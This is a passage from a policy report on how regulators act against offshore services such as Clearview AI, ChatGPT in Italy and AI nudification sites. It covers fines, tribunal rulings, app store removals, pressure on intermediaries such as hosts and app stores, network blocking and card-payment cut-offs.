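The decision model also implies that ignoring the fines was in Clearview's financial interest. The company earns nothing in the EU, so V is zero, and F has been zero as well. Compliance would remove part of the product that it sells elsewhere.

Regulators have had more success with Clearview's potential customers. Sweden fined its own police about €250,000 in 2021 for using Clearview, and the Dutch authority has warned Dutch organisations that they risk heavy penalties if they use it. The threat is credible because regulators can find a European police force and collect a fine from it. This may help explain why Clearview has no EU customers. However, its British trials had ended by March 2020, before any of these decisions and after press reports had exposed the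 company.

### The British ruling on monitoring and foreign police

Clearview did not challenge the EU decisions, according to noyb, but it did appeal in Britain. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator, had fined it £7,552,800 and ordered it to delete British residents' data. In October 2023 the First-tier Tribunal, which hears appeals against the ICO, decided that the ICO had no jurisdiction. The Upper Tribunal reversed that decision on 6 October 2025.

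The tribunals had to decide what counts as monitoring behaviour. Clearview argued that collecting and indexing pictures is not monitoring unless the company also analyses what people do. The Upper Tribunal held that automated collection, sorting and storage can be enough if the purpose is to allow later profiling, even by another company. Clifford Chance's *ICO v Clearview AI* (2025) explains that the tribunal adopted the ICO's comparison with a security camera in a hotel lobby, which monitors guests even if nobody watches the recording. On this reading, Clearview itself monitors people, because the links and text it stores with each face can reveal a person's job, friends and habits.

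The Upper Tribunal also agreed with the First-tier Tribunal that the law covers a company whose processing is merely "related to" monitoring by its clients. Otherwise, it reasoned, a business could escape the law by giving the data collection to one company and the surveillance to another.

Clearview's other main argument rested on the fact that its clients are foreign police forces and security agencies. The GDPR does not apply to activities "outside the scope of Union law", and Clearview said that these must include the work of foreign states and of contractors closely involved in it. It argued that regulating the contractor would indirectly regulate the foreign state. The Upper Tribunal read the exception narrowly, as covering only powers that EU members had kept for themselves. It added that a private company selling services to a government does not generally share that government's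 immunity.

Clearview's barrister also relied on an English principle that Parliament does not normally legislate for foreigners abroad, partly because such laws would be futile in practice. The judges accepted the principle but found it of little help because the GDPR expressly covers companies abroad. The difficulty of collecting the fine had no bearing on the question they were deciding, which was whether the law applied to Clearview.

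The Upper Tribunal gave Clearview permission to appeal in December 2025 (ICO, *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc*, 2025, updated). The Court of Appeal heard the case from 19 to 21 October 2026 and had apparently not ruled by early December. *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026) describes the three grounds, taken from the written argument of Privacy International, a charity that supports the ICO in the case: whether Clearview itself monitors behaviour, whether its clients' monitoring is enough, and whether work for foreign states is exempt. The charity argues that the appeal must fail if Clearview does its own monitoring, because the company does not claim state immunity for itself. Clearview has also argued that an order to delete data could end its business (Burt, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*,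 2026).

If Clearview loses, the case goes back to the First-tier Tribunal, which has yet to decide whether the company broke the law and whether the fine was proportionate. The ICO is therefore unlikely to be able to demand payment until at least five years after it imposed the fine, and it would then face the same obstacles in American courts that Ofcom faces. The ruling matters more for foreign companies with British assets or customers, since they can no longer assume that British data protection law doesn't cover passive data collection.

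### Action against Clearview's managers

After the fines failed, noyb filed a criminal complaint against Clearview and its managers in Austria on 28 October 2025 (Reuters, *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations*, 2025). The GDPR lets EU countries add their own criminal penalties, and Austria punishes some deliberate misuse of personal data with up to a year in prison. Only prosecutors can bring criminal charges, and they do not appear to have done so, although some headlines called the complaint "criminal charges".

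Even a conviction might not lead to extradition to Austria, because American extradition treaties generally require an offence that carries more than a year in prison in both countries. The realistic threat, which noyb emphasises, is arrest during a trip to Europe. That could deter an executive who has family or investors there or attends conferences there.

The Dutch authority announced its own inquiry into Clearview's directors in September 2024. It considers directors liable if they know about the violations, can stop them and knowingly let them continue, according to PPC Land's *Criminal charges filed against Clearview AI after regulatory fines fail*. Clearview's directors would find it hard to deny knowing about the violations after so many published decisions. The authority has not announced a penalty against any of them.

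### Italy's orders against AI services

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, has often acted against AI services before other European regulators did. Its main tool has been an urgent order to stop processing the data of people in Italy, which it can issue within days, long before it decides on a fine.

Italy's data protection authority used this power against ChatGPT on 30 March 2023. OpenAI had no EU office at the time, but it blocked Italian visitors almost at once and negotiated. It restored the service on 28 April with a fuller privacy notice, a form for objecting to the use of personal data in training, and an age check for users in Italy. It also offered to delete inaccurate information about people, but said it was technically unable to correct it.

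The regulator's attempt to fine OpenAI took longer and was less successful. In December 2024 the Garante fined the company €15 million, partly for training ChatGPT on personal data without a proper legal basis. OpenAI appealed, and a court in Rome suspended the fine in March 2025 and reportedly annulled it a year later. By then, almost three years had passed since OpenAI made the changes to get back into Italy.

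OpenAI said that the fine was nearly 20 times its Italian revenue in the relevant period, which implies revenue of less than €1 million. That revenue alone hardly justified a month of negotiation, but OpenAI had reason to worry about the whole EU market, because other European authorities had begun to examine ChatGPT and the EDPB set up a task force on it in April 2023.

Some users in Italy got around the block on ChatGPT. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky (2023) compared the hourly output of more than 8,000 GitHub programmers in Italy and other European countries. Output in Italy fell by about half for two working days and then recovered. Data on Google searches and Tor use also showed a rise in the use of tools for bypassing blocks. The recovery is consistent with programmers soon regaining access, though some may have gone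 back to working without ChatGPT.

The Garante issued a similar order in February 2023 against Replika, a companion chatbot from the American company Luka, over risks to children and emotionally vulnerable people. That month Luka removed erotic role-play for users worldwide, then restored it for existing customers in March. The order may have contributed to the removal, but it did not require a worldwide change, and Luka had other reasons to worry about sexual content. In 2025 the Garante fined Luka €5 million and found that its age checks were still inadequate.

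DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, was less cooperative. In January 2025 the Garante asked DeepSeek what personal data it collected and where it stored them. The app disappeared from the Italian app stores the next day, and the company replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply. The Garante ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, but people in Italy could still reach the chatbot through its website.

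DeepSeek cooperated more with other regulators. In South Korea it appointed a local agent in February 2025, suspended new downloads and brought the app back in April after changing its privacy practices. It later gave Italy's competition authority commitments to warn users more clearly about false answers. Its first reply to the Garante was therefore a poor predictor of how it would treat regulators once it had many users to keep.

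In October 2025, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, issued an urgent temporary ban against a nudification service that it traced to a company in the British Virgin Islands, MLex reported. Data protection law let Italy act 14 months before the AI Act's specific ban took effect. However, Mantzarlis's check of the largest sites in December 2026 showed that nudification services were still available.

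OpenAI's appeal seems to have led to the only court review of a Garante decision among these four cases. The orders worked best against companies that wanted European customers and could keep selling their product after making the changes. The nudification service probably had no product it could still sell after such changes.

### How other foreign websites responded

Clearview and ChatGPT are unusual companies, so studies of ordinary websites give a better idea of the GDPR's wider effect abroad.

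Christian Peukert and colleagues (2022), in *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*, followed more than 110,000 websites from a year before the GDPR took effect until six months after. They counted each site's connections to outside technology companies, such as advertisers and analytics services, which often receive data about visitors. Websites cut these connections substantially, including those that the GDPR did not legally bind. Smaller sites changed more than popular ones. Some sites that were not bound may have misunderstood the law or wanted to be safe, and others may have used software that its supplier had changed for all customers.

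The effect may not have lasted. In *Privacy and Market Concentration*, Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg (2023) tracked more than 27,000 leading websites as a visitor from the EU would see them. The websites' use of outside technology companies fell by 15% in the week after the law took effect but returned to its earlier level by the end of 2018. One plausible explanation is that websites prepared for strict enforcement and relaxed when it did not come. Both studies measure compliance imperfectly because they track only connections that an outsider can see, and a website can keep a connection lawfully or misuse data without one.

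Many American publishers blocked European readers rather than comply. Joseph O'Connor, a web developer in Britain, counted more than 1,000 American news sites that were still unavailable in the EU in August 2018, including about a third of the 100 largest American newspapers. A newspaper in Chicago earns little from readers in Belgium, so blocking them costs less than reviewing every advertising contract. Some of the blocks lasted for years.

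Other companies stayed but treated Europeans differently. In *Cost-Based California Effects*, Jens Frankenreiter (2022) examined the privacy policies of American online services and found that many gave European users rights that they did not give Americans. The policies show that many firms thought it worth the trouble to separate their users by region, though they do not prove what the firms did with the data.

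There is much less evidence on Article 27, because the EU keeps no central register of representatives. Clearview never appointed one, and the Italian, Greek, Austrian and Dutch authorities counted that against it. In 2021 the Dutch authority fined Locatefamily.com, a foreign website that published people's addresses and telephone numbers, €525,000 for having no representative. Regulators most need a contact at companies that plan to ignore European law, but the requirement is weakest there because those companies have no reason to name one.

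### What carries over to AI content rules

The evidence on fines should apply almost unchanged to AI content rules. A nudification site with no European assets is in the same position as Clearview, and a larger maximum fine would not make the money easier to collect. The Italian orders are a more promising model. OpenAI responded within days to an order that threatened its access to users, whereas the fine led to years of litigation. An AI regulator with the power to issue urgent temporary orders could expect similar results from large commercial providers.

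Deletion orders are a poor model for content rules, because deleting data does not necessarily prevent an output. Clearview needs a stored database, so erasing a person's pictures would protect her until the company collected them again. A nudification tool needs only the photograph a user has just uploaded. Its operator could delete every picture after a minute and still produce a fake nude of the same woman the next day if someone uploaded her photograph again. To prevent that, the operator would have to check consent or refuse the request every time, even as users found new ways around its filters. Deleting training data would not help much either, since a model that has learned to generate naked bodies does not need the victim's picture in its training set.

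A regulator can check an image generator's outputs for compliance by testing it from outside, as Mantzarlis did, but it needs access to Clearview's servers to see whether the company has deleted any data. Individuals can ask a company what data it holds about them, but Clearview did not answer when one of Solomon's reporters in the EU asked.

The GDPR covered Clearview, even though it had no European customers, because Clearview monitors people. The GDPR probably does not cover a nudification site abroad that actually blocks European visitors, even if an American user uploads a Frenchwoman's photograph to it. Such a site no longer offers Europeans a service, and making a fake nude of someone is hard to describe as monitoring her behaviour, even on the Upper Tribunal's broad reading. In that case, the GDPR probably protects her no better than the AI Act does.

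## Acting through platforms, app stores, search engines and hosts

A regulator that cannot make an offshore provider obey can sometimes make the provider's suppliers stop serving it. Nudification sites depend largely on mainstream technology companies, many of which have staff and assets in the countries that ban the tools. But a provider can replace some suppliers within hours, and action against others can cut off people who have nothing to do with the provider.

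### Mapping what a service depends on

An investigator can find most of a website's dependencies without the owner's help:

1. Look up the registrar, the company that sold the web address. Public records usually name the registrar but hide the owner.
2. Check which company answers visitors' requests. This is often a content delivery network such as Cloudflare, which stores copies of a site near its visitors and protects it from attacks. The network hides the host behind it, but may name the host in response to a complaint or court order.
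3. Read the page's code for outside sign-in, analytics and payment services.
4. Search the app stores and advertising libraries for the same brand, developer or web address.
5. Use traffic estimates to see how visitors arrive.
6. Compare icons, contact addresses and terms of use with those of other sites, to find sites with the same owner.

Some dependencies stay hidden. A site may send each photograph to another company's AI model, for example, and outsiders cannot see that connection.

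Company details can also mislead. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found that one of the busiest nudification sites was registered in England and Belize, with terms of use under Estonian law. One company collected the customers' money and another provided the service. A British court could act against the English company, but the owner might keep the site running through the other.

### Choosing where to apply pressure

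Four tests help to choose among the intermediaries on the map:

- Does the intermediary have staff or assets in the country, so that a court can compel it to act?
- How many of the service's users, or how much of what it needs to operate, does the intermediary control?
- How easily could the provider replace it?
- Could it act against this service without harming lawful users?

The table gives typical answers to the last three. Local presence depends on the company and the country.

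| Intermediary | What it controls | Where its action takes effect | Ease of replacement | Risk to lawful users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| App store | Installation, updates and often payment | One country or worldwide | Hard on iPhones, though customers can use a website | Low for a dedicated tool, higher for a general photo editor |
| Search engine | How new users find the service | One country or worldwide | Hard, because there are few large rivals | Low if it removes specific pages |
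| Social network | Advertising and links | One country or worldwide | Easy, with new accounts | Low |
| Registrar | The web address | Worldwide | Easy, but regular visitors must find the new address | Low |
| Content delivery network | Speed and protection from attacks | Usually worldwide | Fairly easy | Low if it drops one customer |
| Host | The running service | Worldwide | Easy for a simple site | Low if the site has its own account |
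| Internet provider | Access from one country | That country | The provider cannot replace it, but users can get around a block | High if it blocks an address that many sites share |

As the decision model showed, a worldwide cut-off is a greater threat than action in one country only if it lasts.

Suppose Marigold, the invented image generator, earns 60% of its income through an iPhone app and 40% through its website, with a tenth of each coming from France. If Apple removes the app from its French store, Marigold loses up to 6% of its income for as long as the removal lasts. If a registrar suspends its web address, Marigold loses 40% of its income until the website recovers. If the website fully recovers after ten days, the loss is about 1% of a year's income, so the French removal could cost Marigold more if it lasts long enough, even though it affects only one country.

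### What EU law requires of intermediaries

Under the Digital Services Act, a host can lose its protection from liability if it learns of illegal content and does not act quickly. A precise notice from a victim or regulator therefore puts it under pressure to act, even though the Act does not require hosts or platforms to monitor everything they carry. The Act's definition of illegal content includes offers of illegal products and services. Since 2 December 2026, this should cover an app store's listing for a banned nudification tool. Before then, a store could more easily argue that the app was lawful and only some of its uses were illegal.

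App stores must also collect a business seller's name, address and payment details before the seller can offer apps to EU consumers. A regulator that cannot identify a website's owner may therefore be able to identify the same person through an app, unless the details are false.

The largest platforms and search engines must also assess and reduce the risks their services create. On the day the AI Act's ban took effect, the European Commission formally questioned Apple's App Store, Google Play, Google Search and Meta about nudification apps on their services. It asked whether they had properly assessed the risk of fuelling gender-based violence, and what they were doing to stop users, including minors, from downloading illegal apps.

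These requests are an early step and do not mean that the Commission has found a breach or opened formal proceedings. But it can use the answers to build a case, and it can fine a company for giving a misleading answer. Apple, Google and Meta all have subsidiaries and large revenues in Europe, so unlike most nudification sites, they would find it hard to avoid paying a fine.

The same law is much weaker against the sites themselves. Offlimits, a Dutch organisation that works against online abuse, examined ten nudification sites and found that most gave no information about who ran them. It points out that any of the 27 EU countries may enforce the Digital Services Act against a foreign service that has not named a representative. However, they have no way to collect a fine from an owner they cannot identify.

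As a last resort, a national regulator can ask a court to restrict access to a service temporarily, initially for four weeks. The breach must be continuing and causing serious harm, and must involve a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. A site that makes child sexual abuse images would presumably qualify, but it is less certain that a site that makes fake nudes of adults would.

### British court orders and the gap over app stores

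The UK's Online Safety Act lets Ofcom ask a court for two kinds of order against firms that support a service or provide access to it. A service restriction order requires supporting firms, such as payment companies, advertising firms and search engines, to withdraw their support. An access restriction order requires internet providers or app stores to impede access from the UK. The court can make an access restriction order only if a service restriction order would not be enough to prevent significant harm. In urgent cases, it can make an interim order before Ofcom has finished investigating.

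Both kinds of order depend on a breach of the Online Safety Act. For a nudification site that publishes pornography, the obvious breach is a lack of age checks. If the site introduced effective checks, Ofcom might have no grounds to ask for an order, even if supplying the tool was still a crime.

The British Act only partly covers app stores. A court can order a store to restrict a particular app, but stores, unlike social networks and search engines, do not have to assess whether their listings expose people to illegal content. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue wants ministers to use their existing power to bring app stores fully within the Act. Until they do, Ofcom has to find each app, show that the service behind it has broken the Act and persuade a court to intervene. The European Commission, by contrast, can ask Apple and Google what they are doing about all such apps. The British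 Act may not cover a photo editor that publishes no pornography and does not let users see each other's content.

### Nudification apps in the Apple and Google stores

Apple and Google already prohibited apps that digitally undress people when the Tech Transparency Project, an American research group, searched their stores in January 2026 for words such as "nudify" and "undress". The group tested the top results, along with apps from a list shared by the broadcaster CNBC, on AI-generated pictures of fictional women. Its report, *Nudify Apps Widely Available in Apple and Google App Stores*, identified 55 apps on Google Play and 47 in the Apple App Store that could partly or completely undress a woman. Because 38 were in both stores, there were 64 different apps in total.

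AppMagic, an analytics firm, estimated that these apps had 705 million downloads and $117 million in revenue in total. Apple and Google take up to 30% of payments made inside apps, so their combined share was at most about $35 million.

The totals overstate the use of these apps for nudification. The researchers included apps that could only put a woman in a bikini, which the EU ban does not cover. Many of the apps were general video makers or face-swap tools, and most of their users may have wanted nothing sexual. One app with more than 10 million downloads also made talking avatars and dance videos.

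After receiving the list, Apple said it had removed 28 apps and warned other developers to fix theirs. Google removed 31. Some developers changed their products instead. One dress-up app had blurred a nude result but let the user tap to see it, and its Polish developer released an Android version with stricter filters within days of the test. Blocking nudes loses a developer like this little business, while removal from the stores could lose it most. A dedicated nudification app would lose as much business from a working filter as from removal.

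The removals left many apps in place. In March, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue still found some in both stores by searching for common promotional terms. In April, the Tech Transparency Project found that searches still led to such apps and that the stores ran advertisements for similar ones, according to Bloomberg Government's *Apple, Google Offer ‘Nudify’ Apps Despite Policies Against Them* (2026). When the institute repeated its searches in June, it found none.

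The June result is good evidence that the stores acted against apps sold openly for undressing people, but it does not show that the stores were free of apps that could do it. Someone who searches for "undress" will not find an app whose seller calls it a face-swapper, photo editor or clothes changer, even if it easily produces nudes. A store could also get the same result by suppressing the search terms and leaving the apps in place.

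About a month later, San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, demanded that Apple and Google remove 13 apps, eight from Apple's store and five from Google's. TechSpot reports that the apps' sellers advertised them mainly as face-swapping tools. Apple replied that it had removed three and was closing the developers' accounts, according to InternetUA's *Apple та Google мають видаляти додатки для оголення зображень людей* (2026).

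More recent figures are larger but measure different things. *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps* (Sherman, 2026) cites a WIRED investigation of more than 400 apps that people could use to make deepfakes, and a new Tech Transparency Project figure of $3.9 billion in revenue. The revenue figure includes Grok, which people also pay for as an ordinary chatbot, so it is not evidence that the market has grown more than thirtyfold since January.

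The stores could catch more of these apps by testing them with uploaded pictures instead of checking their descriptions. They would have to repeat the tests, because much of the image generation happens on the developer's servers, and a developer can change what those servers allow after the store approves the app.

### How visitors reach nudification websites

Removing an app does not affect a website that offers the same function. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue estimated that the ten most popular nudification sites had 161 million visits between December 2025 and February 2026.

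| How visitors arrived | Share of visits |
|---|---|
| Directly | 52.5% |
| Unpaid search results | 25.0% |
| Links on other websites | 16.1% |
| Social media | 3.6% |
| Display advertising | 2.7% |

Direct visits include those from people who type the address or use a bookmark. They also include many visits through links in private messages, which analytics firms often cannot trace.

Search engines probably account for more of the traffic to nudification sites than the 25% attributed to them. The institute found articles recommending nudification tools among the top results on Google, Bing and Yahoo, including one on a crochet website. Someone who finds such an article through a search and follows its link is counted as arriving from another website. Some people who now visit directly must also have first found the site through a search. A search engine that removed only the nudification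 sites would leave these articles in its results. All six AI chatbots that the institute asked for a list of tools refused.

A search engine and a registrar would be more effective acting together than alone. If the registrar suspends a site's address, many of its regular visitors will search for the new one, and they are less likely to find it if the search engine is also removing the replacement pages. The search engine would have to keep removing them, because an owner can keep making new ones, as the distributor in the *Equustek* case did.

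Social networks accounted for a small share of visits, but that was still 5.8 million visits in three months, including 1.8 million from YouTube and 1.3 million from X. Social networks may matter more to new sites, which have no regular visitors and do not yet rank well in search results.

### Shared suppliers and quick replacement

The institute's survey of 181 sites found that about 58% used Cloudflare's network, 16% used the cloud hosting company Vercel, and about 36% had registered their addresses through Namecheap. *Deepfakes, Real Enforcement Challenges* (Louk, 2026) reports that in an earlier analysis of 85 sites, 62 used Amazon or Cloudflare and 54 used Google's sign-in system. The institute stresses that it has no evidence that the suppliers knew what these customers were doing.

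There are also fewer owners than sites. Registration records hid the owner in 80% of cases, but a study of 28 busy sites found at least 12 groups of web addresses with matching icons. Other sites shared a server, a support email address or a company named in their terms of use. Several matches are more convincing than a matching icon alone, which is weak evidence because separate owners might use the same ready-made software. A supplier that knows which sites belong together can remove them all at once, before the owner directs customers to a spare site.

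This concentration means a handful of companies could disrupt most of the market. They may not need a court order, because their terms of service already give them grounds to act. Louk notes that the terms of registrars, hosts and app stores almost always prohibit child sexual abuse material and often prohibit intimate images shared without consent.

But customers may be able to replace a supplier easily even if it serves many of them. A site that loses Cloudflare keeps its server and can use a rival network. The institute found that the most common software setup among the sites lets an owner relaunch quickly after losing a web address. A nudification site also has little to move, only a model, some code and its customer accounts. The largest site for sharing sexual deepfakes was more vulnerable because it depended on an archive. It closed in May 2025 after a service provider cut it off.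 The closure was due to lost data, according to a notice on the site.

*No Easy Way Out* (2024), by Anh Vu, Alice Hutchings and Ross Anderson, is the most thorough study of this problem. It examines Kiwi Farms, the American forum that later sued Ofcom. Cloudflare and several other companies cut the forum off in 2022 after a campaign against it over harassment. The study found that the forum suffered outages for several weeks and some activity moved to Telegram, but users returned once the campaign lost momentum. A nudification business might give up sooner because it loses sales whenever it is offline, but it also has less to rebuild.

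The decision model gives a rough idea of how often suppliers would have to remove a site. If the EU provides 17% of the site's income, leaving the EU market costs the owner the equivalent of 62 days' worldwide income each year. If each removal takes the site offline for three days, suppliers would have to remove it about 21 times a year to cost the owner as much. If they coordinated to keep it offline for two weeks each time, five removals would be enough.

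This calculation assumes that the removals would stop if the site left the EU. A company enforcing its own terms has no reason to stop, since the site breaks them wherever its customers live. Enforcement can still reduce the number of fake nudes, but it gives the site's owner no incentive to block Europeans. A regulator that wants the site to leave the EU has to make clear that leaving will end the pressure, but it should not offer this if it wants the site closed.

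### Lawsuits by Meta and San Francisco

In June 2025 Meta sued a company in Hong Kong, where the company is based, to stop it from advertising nudification apps on Facebook and Instagram. Meta said the company had repeatedly got around its advertising checks. By suing in Hong Kong, Meta avoided having to get a judgment from another country recognised there. The suit sought only to keep the company's advertisements off Meta's platforms, so winning it would not shut down the apps.

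Other advertisers continued to promote nudification tools on Facebook and Instagram. The news site Indicator found at least 9,156 advertisements for 11 such tools on the two platforms in the weeks after 10 September 2025, bringing its count for the year to more than 25,000. Meta earns money from advertisements it fails to catch, so a regulator should judge it by how many get through rather than by whether it sues some advertisers.

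In August 2024 San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 nudification sites, which had drawn more than 200 million visits in six months. Yvonne Meré, the chief deputy city attorney, explained in the Los Angeles Times' *AI-powered deepfake nude websites are targeted by San Francisco city attorney’s lawsuit* (2024) that victims would struggle to bring such a case because they cannot tell from the image which site made it. The city could sue without a particular victim because it used California's law against unfair business practices.

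Ten deepfake pornography sites had shut down by June 2025 (San Francisco City Attorney, *City Attorney shuts down 10 websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography*, 2025). One operator had accepted a permanent ban on running such sites and agreed to pay $100,000. Louk, who works in the same office, reports a second settlement and says that most of the sites in the original suit are no longer accessible. By February 2026 the city had sued the operators of 22 services (Mantzarlis, *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers*, 2026).

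This is a better record than most regulators have against small offshore sites, and it shows that some operators will settle when a court can reach them. But the market has not obviously shrunk. The main site of one service that San Francisco sued had almost 2 million visits in October 2025, more than twice its monthly average from December 2024 to May 2025. Indicator also found that visits to ten leading sites had risen by 4% in six months. Some customers of the closed sites probably moved to the remaining ones.

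In October 2025, a New Jersey teenager sued the operator of the same service, which a classmate had used to make fake nudes of her. Her complaint names a company in the British Virgin Islands and alleges that people in Belarus run it. She had already sued the classmate, whom she was unusually lucky to identify. Louk concludes that public authorities should bring more of these cases, because a single victim can rarely pursue an operator across several countries.

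The city's letters to Apple and Google apply the same pressure to intermediaries. California's law now covers anyone who knowingly facilitates, or recklessly aids or abets, the making of sexual deepfakes. In the letters, the city warned of civil penalties and gave the companies 28 days to contact it. Apple and Google might invoke section 230, the liability shield that Google used against the *Equustek* order. The city has a possible answer, because it also accuses them of processing the payments and taking a commission. In 2025 a federal judge in California let similar claims over casino apps proceed, reasoning that a company is not acting as a publisher when it processes payments.

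### Network blocking

A country can also order its internet providers to block a site, which requires no cooperation from the site's owner or any foreign company. In 2026, Brazil's Justice Ministry asked the federal police and the data protection agency to investigate and block 80 sites that make fake nudes. The online safety group SaferNet Brasil had identified the sites, according to the OECD's *Brazilian Ministry Moves to Block AI Deepfake Nude Sites*.

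Internet providers usually block either a site's domain name or its IP address. Blocking the name affects only that site, but users can often avoid the block by changing a setting, and the owner can register another name. An IP block is harder for an ordinary user to avoid, but it may also block many unrelated sites that share the address.

Blocking by IP address has repeatedly cut off lawful sites. In 2013 Australia's financial regulator tried to block a fraudulent investment site this way and cut off about 1,200 other sites. Since early 2025, Spanish internet providers acting under court orders against pirated broadcasts have blocked Cloudflare addresses during football matches, making many lawful sites unavailable. More than half of the nudification sites in the institute's survey use Cloudflare, so blocking them by IP address would carry the same risk, and blocking them by domain name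 would be safer.

Users can get around both kinds of block with a VPN. When Britain's age checks for pornography began in July 2025, the VPN company Proton reported that British sign-ups had risen by more than 1,400%. The figure shows a sudden rise in demand for VPNs, but it doesn't measure how many people used one to avoid the checks, and Proton had an interest in publicising it.

When a site is blocked, users may be more likely to switch to another site than to use a VPN. David Lang and colleagues, in *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (2025), studied American states that had introduced age checks for pornography. Searches for the largest site that obeyed the laws fell by 51%, while searches for a large site that did not rose by 48%. Searches for VPNs rose by about 24%. These figures measure interest, not visits, but they suggest that blocking one nudification site would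 mostly benefit its competitors.

Research on film and music piracy suggests that blocking many sites at once works better than blocking one. Brett Danaher and colleagues, in *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* (2020), compared three rounds of blocking in Britain. When internet providers blocked only The Pirate Bay in 2012, users moved to other pirate sites or used VPNs. Blocking 19 sites in 2013 and 53 in 2014 reduced piracy overall and increased the use of paid services. Brazil's list of 80 sites is closer to the later rounds, but its effect may differ because people who give up piracy can buy films legally, whereas nudification tools have no lawful substitute. The authorities would also have to keep adding new addresses to the list.

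## Cutting off payments

A website that loses its address can register another within minutes for a few dollars, but replacing its card payment service has usually been much harder. In *Priceless*, McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) studied online shops that sold medicines and counterfeit software through spam. They estimated that a shop could spend weeks finding a new bank and lose hundreds of thousands of dollars held by the old one. Nudification sites seem similarly vulnerable because they sell credits and subscriptions, but many also take payments that bypass the ordinary card system.

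### How a card payment works

Suppose a customer in Lyon buys $20 of credits from Marigold, the invented image generator.

1. The customer types a card number into Marigold's payment page. The first digits identify the bank that issued the card.
2. Marigold sends the number and the price to its own bank, usually through a payment processor, a firm that handles the technical work and often recruits merchants for the bank.
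3. Marigold's bank passes the request through a card network, such as Visa or Mastercard, to the customer's bank. The request includes a code for Marigold's type of business.
4. The customer's bank approves or refuses the payment. If it approves, it reserves the money.
5. About a day later the customer's bank sends the money to Marigold's bank, which credits Marigold.

The card network deals with the banks and holds Marigold's bank responsible for Marigold's transactions. If customers dispute their payments months later and Marigold has disappeared, its bank has to refund them. Banks therefore charge risky merchants more. McCoy and colleagues found that an ordinary shop might pay under 2% of its sales in fees, while a high-risk merchant might pay 10% or more. Banks also commonly held back a tenth of a high-risk merchant's revenue for 90 to 180 days.

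The average nudification site in the earlier illustration has sales of $424,000 a year. If all its customers paid by card, its bank would hold roughly $10,000 to $21,000 in reserve at any time. The bank can use that money to cover fines from the card network, so the reserve works as a penalty that can be collected without a foreign court having to enforce it.

Visa puts online adult content in the highest of its three risk tiers, together with gambling, dating services and pharmacies. Merchants in the high-risk categories must let visitors report content that may be illegal and resolve each report within seven business days, according to *Visa Integrity Risk Program (VIRP)*, a guide from the payment processor CCBill. A nudification site can avoid these duties by telling its bank that it sells photo editing, but it risks losing the account if the bank finds out.

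### How a complaint in one country can stop sales elsewhere

The security news site Krebs on Security (2012) explained that the card networks' contracts prohibit merchants from selling anything that is illegal in the buyer's country. When someone complains about such a sale, the network warns the merchant's bank that it may face a fine, and the bank investigates. The rulebook Mastercard (2026) issued in June provides for financial assessments when merchants break the rules, and for ending a bank's participation in the network.

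Suppose a French regulator complains that Marigold sells a banned tool to people in France. If Marigold's bank closes its account, Marigold can no longer accept card payments from customers in Canada or Japan, even though the regulator has no authority there. In the decision model, this raises the share of worldwide income that the provider stands to lose.

Police can start the same process. According to Visa's *Combatting illegal activity*, law enforcement in the Asia-Pacific region tipped the company off about a merchant linked to non-consensual adult content. Visa decided that the merchant had broken its rules, identified the merchant's banks and required them to act. Visa also reports that banks corrected or dropped merchants that broke its rules in five times as many cases in 2024 as in 2020.

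But the complaint does not have to end all sales. Marigold could offer to refuse French cards, and its bank might accept that, because the rule covers only sales that are illegal where the buyer lives. One pharmacy that McCoy and colleagues followed lost several accounts and then stopped offering Visa to American customers, but still offered it to visitors who appeared to be in Europe.

This may be a better result than it sounds for a regulator that only wants the provider out of its own country, because a VPN does not hide which bank issued a card. A site that refuses all French cards would keep out many paying customers whom an ordinary geoblock would miss, but not people who use free trials or pay another way.

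### The campaign against spam shops

Cutting off payments has had one unusually good test. Much of the research team behind it had earlier made 76 card purchases from shops advertised by spam, and found that three banks handled payments for the shops behind more than 95% of the spam. That figure is a share of advertising, not of sales, but it suggested that a few banks mattered far more than the thousands of web addresses in use.

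McCoy and colleagues then followed 40 sales programmes, 25 for medicines and 15 for counterfeit software, over about two years. They attempted 676 orders with Visa cards, and 429 succeeded. The banks that issued the cards told them which bank and merchant account had received each payment. During the study, brand owners began complaining to the card networks about some of these accounts, and the researchers obtained the dates of about 170 complaints.

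In all but a few cases, an account stopped working within 30 days of a complaint. The researchers then tried to buy from the seller again, and the table shows whether the seller could still take cards.

| Next purchases | Medicines, no complaint | Medicines, after a complaint | Software, no complaint | Software, after a complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 49 (35%) | 3 (9%) | 18 (41%) | 2 (13%) |
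| Went through another bank | 66 (47%) | 25 (78%) | 18 (41%) | 8 (50%) |
| Never succeeded | 26 (18%) | 4 (13%) | 8 (18%) | 6 (38%) |
| Accounts | 141 | 32 | 44 | 16 |

Complaints forced the pharmacies to change banks but do not seem to have stopped them from trading. Purchases ended slightly less often after a complaint than after an account closed for some other reason. Software sellers did worse, although the numbers are small and some sellers may have refused orders only because they recognised the researchers.

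Messages from within the trade are better evidence about the software sellers. In November 2011 one programme told its partners that its bank had stopped working and that it was closing while it looked for another. A participant on a Russian-language forum wrote, "The sun is setting on the OEM era" (OEM was the trade's name for counterfeit software), and a week later reported that every such programme had closed. McCoy and colleagues attribute the difference between software sellers and pharmacies to persistence. One large software company had complained about every software programme and pursued each new account, so a bank that took on one of these sellers could expect trouble within weeks. Complaints about medicines covered the pharmacy programmes less completely, and the pharmacies were larger and more profitable.

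The sellers that survived had several ways of coping:

- They screened customers to keep out investigators. Some pharmacies asked for a driving licence or telephoned to confirm an order. This also put off real buyers, and one marketer said that only about 10% of his orders were now going through.
- They described their business falsely. About a tenth of the pharmacy payments carried the wrong business code in 2010, but close to 70% did in the last two months of the study.
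- They borrowed other firms' accounts. One software seller took payments through a car rental agency in Spain.
- They dropped the complainant's products. Two software programmes kept their banks this way, because only the brand owner could complain about its own goods.

Some also tried Western Union, PayPal and Bitcoin, by all accounts without success.

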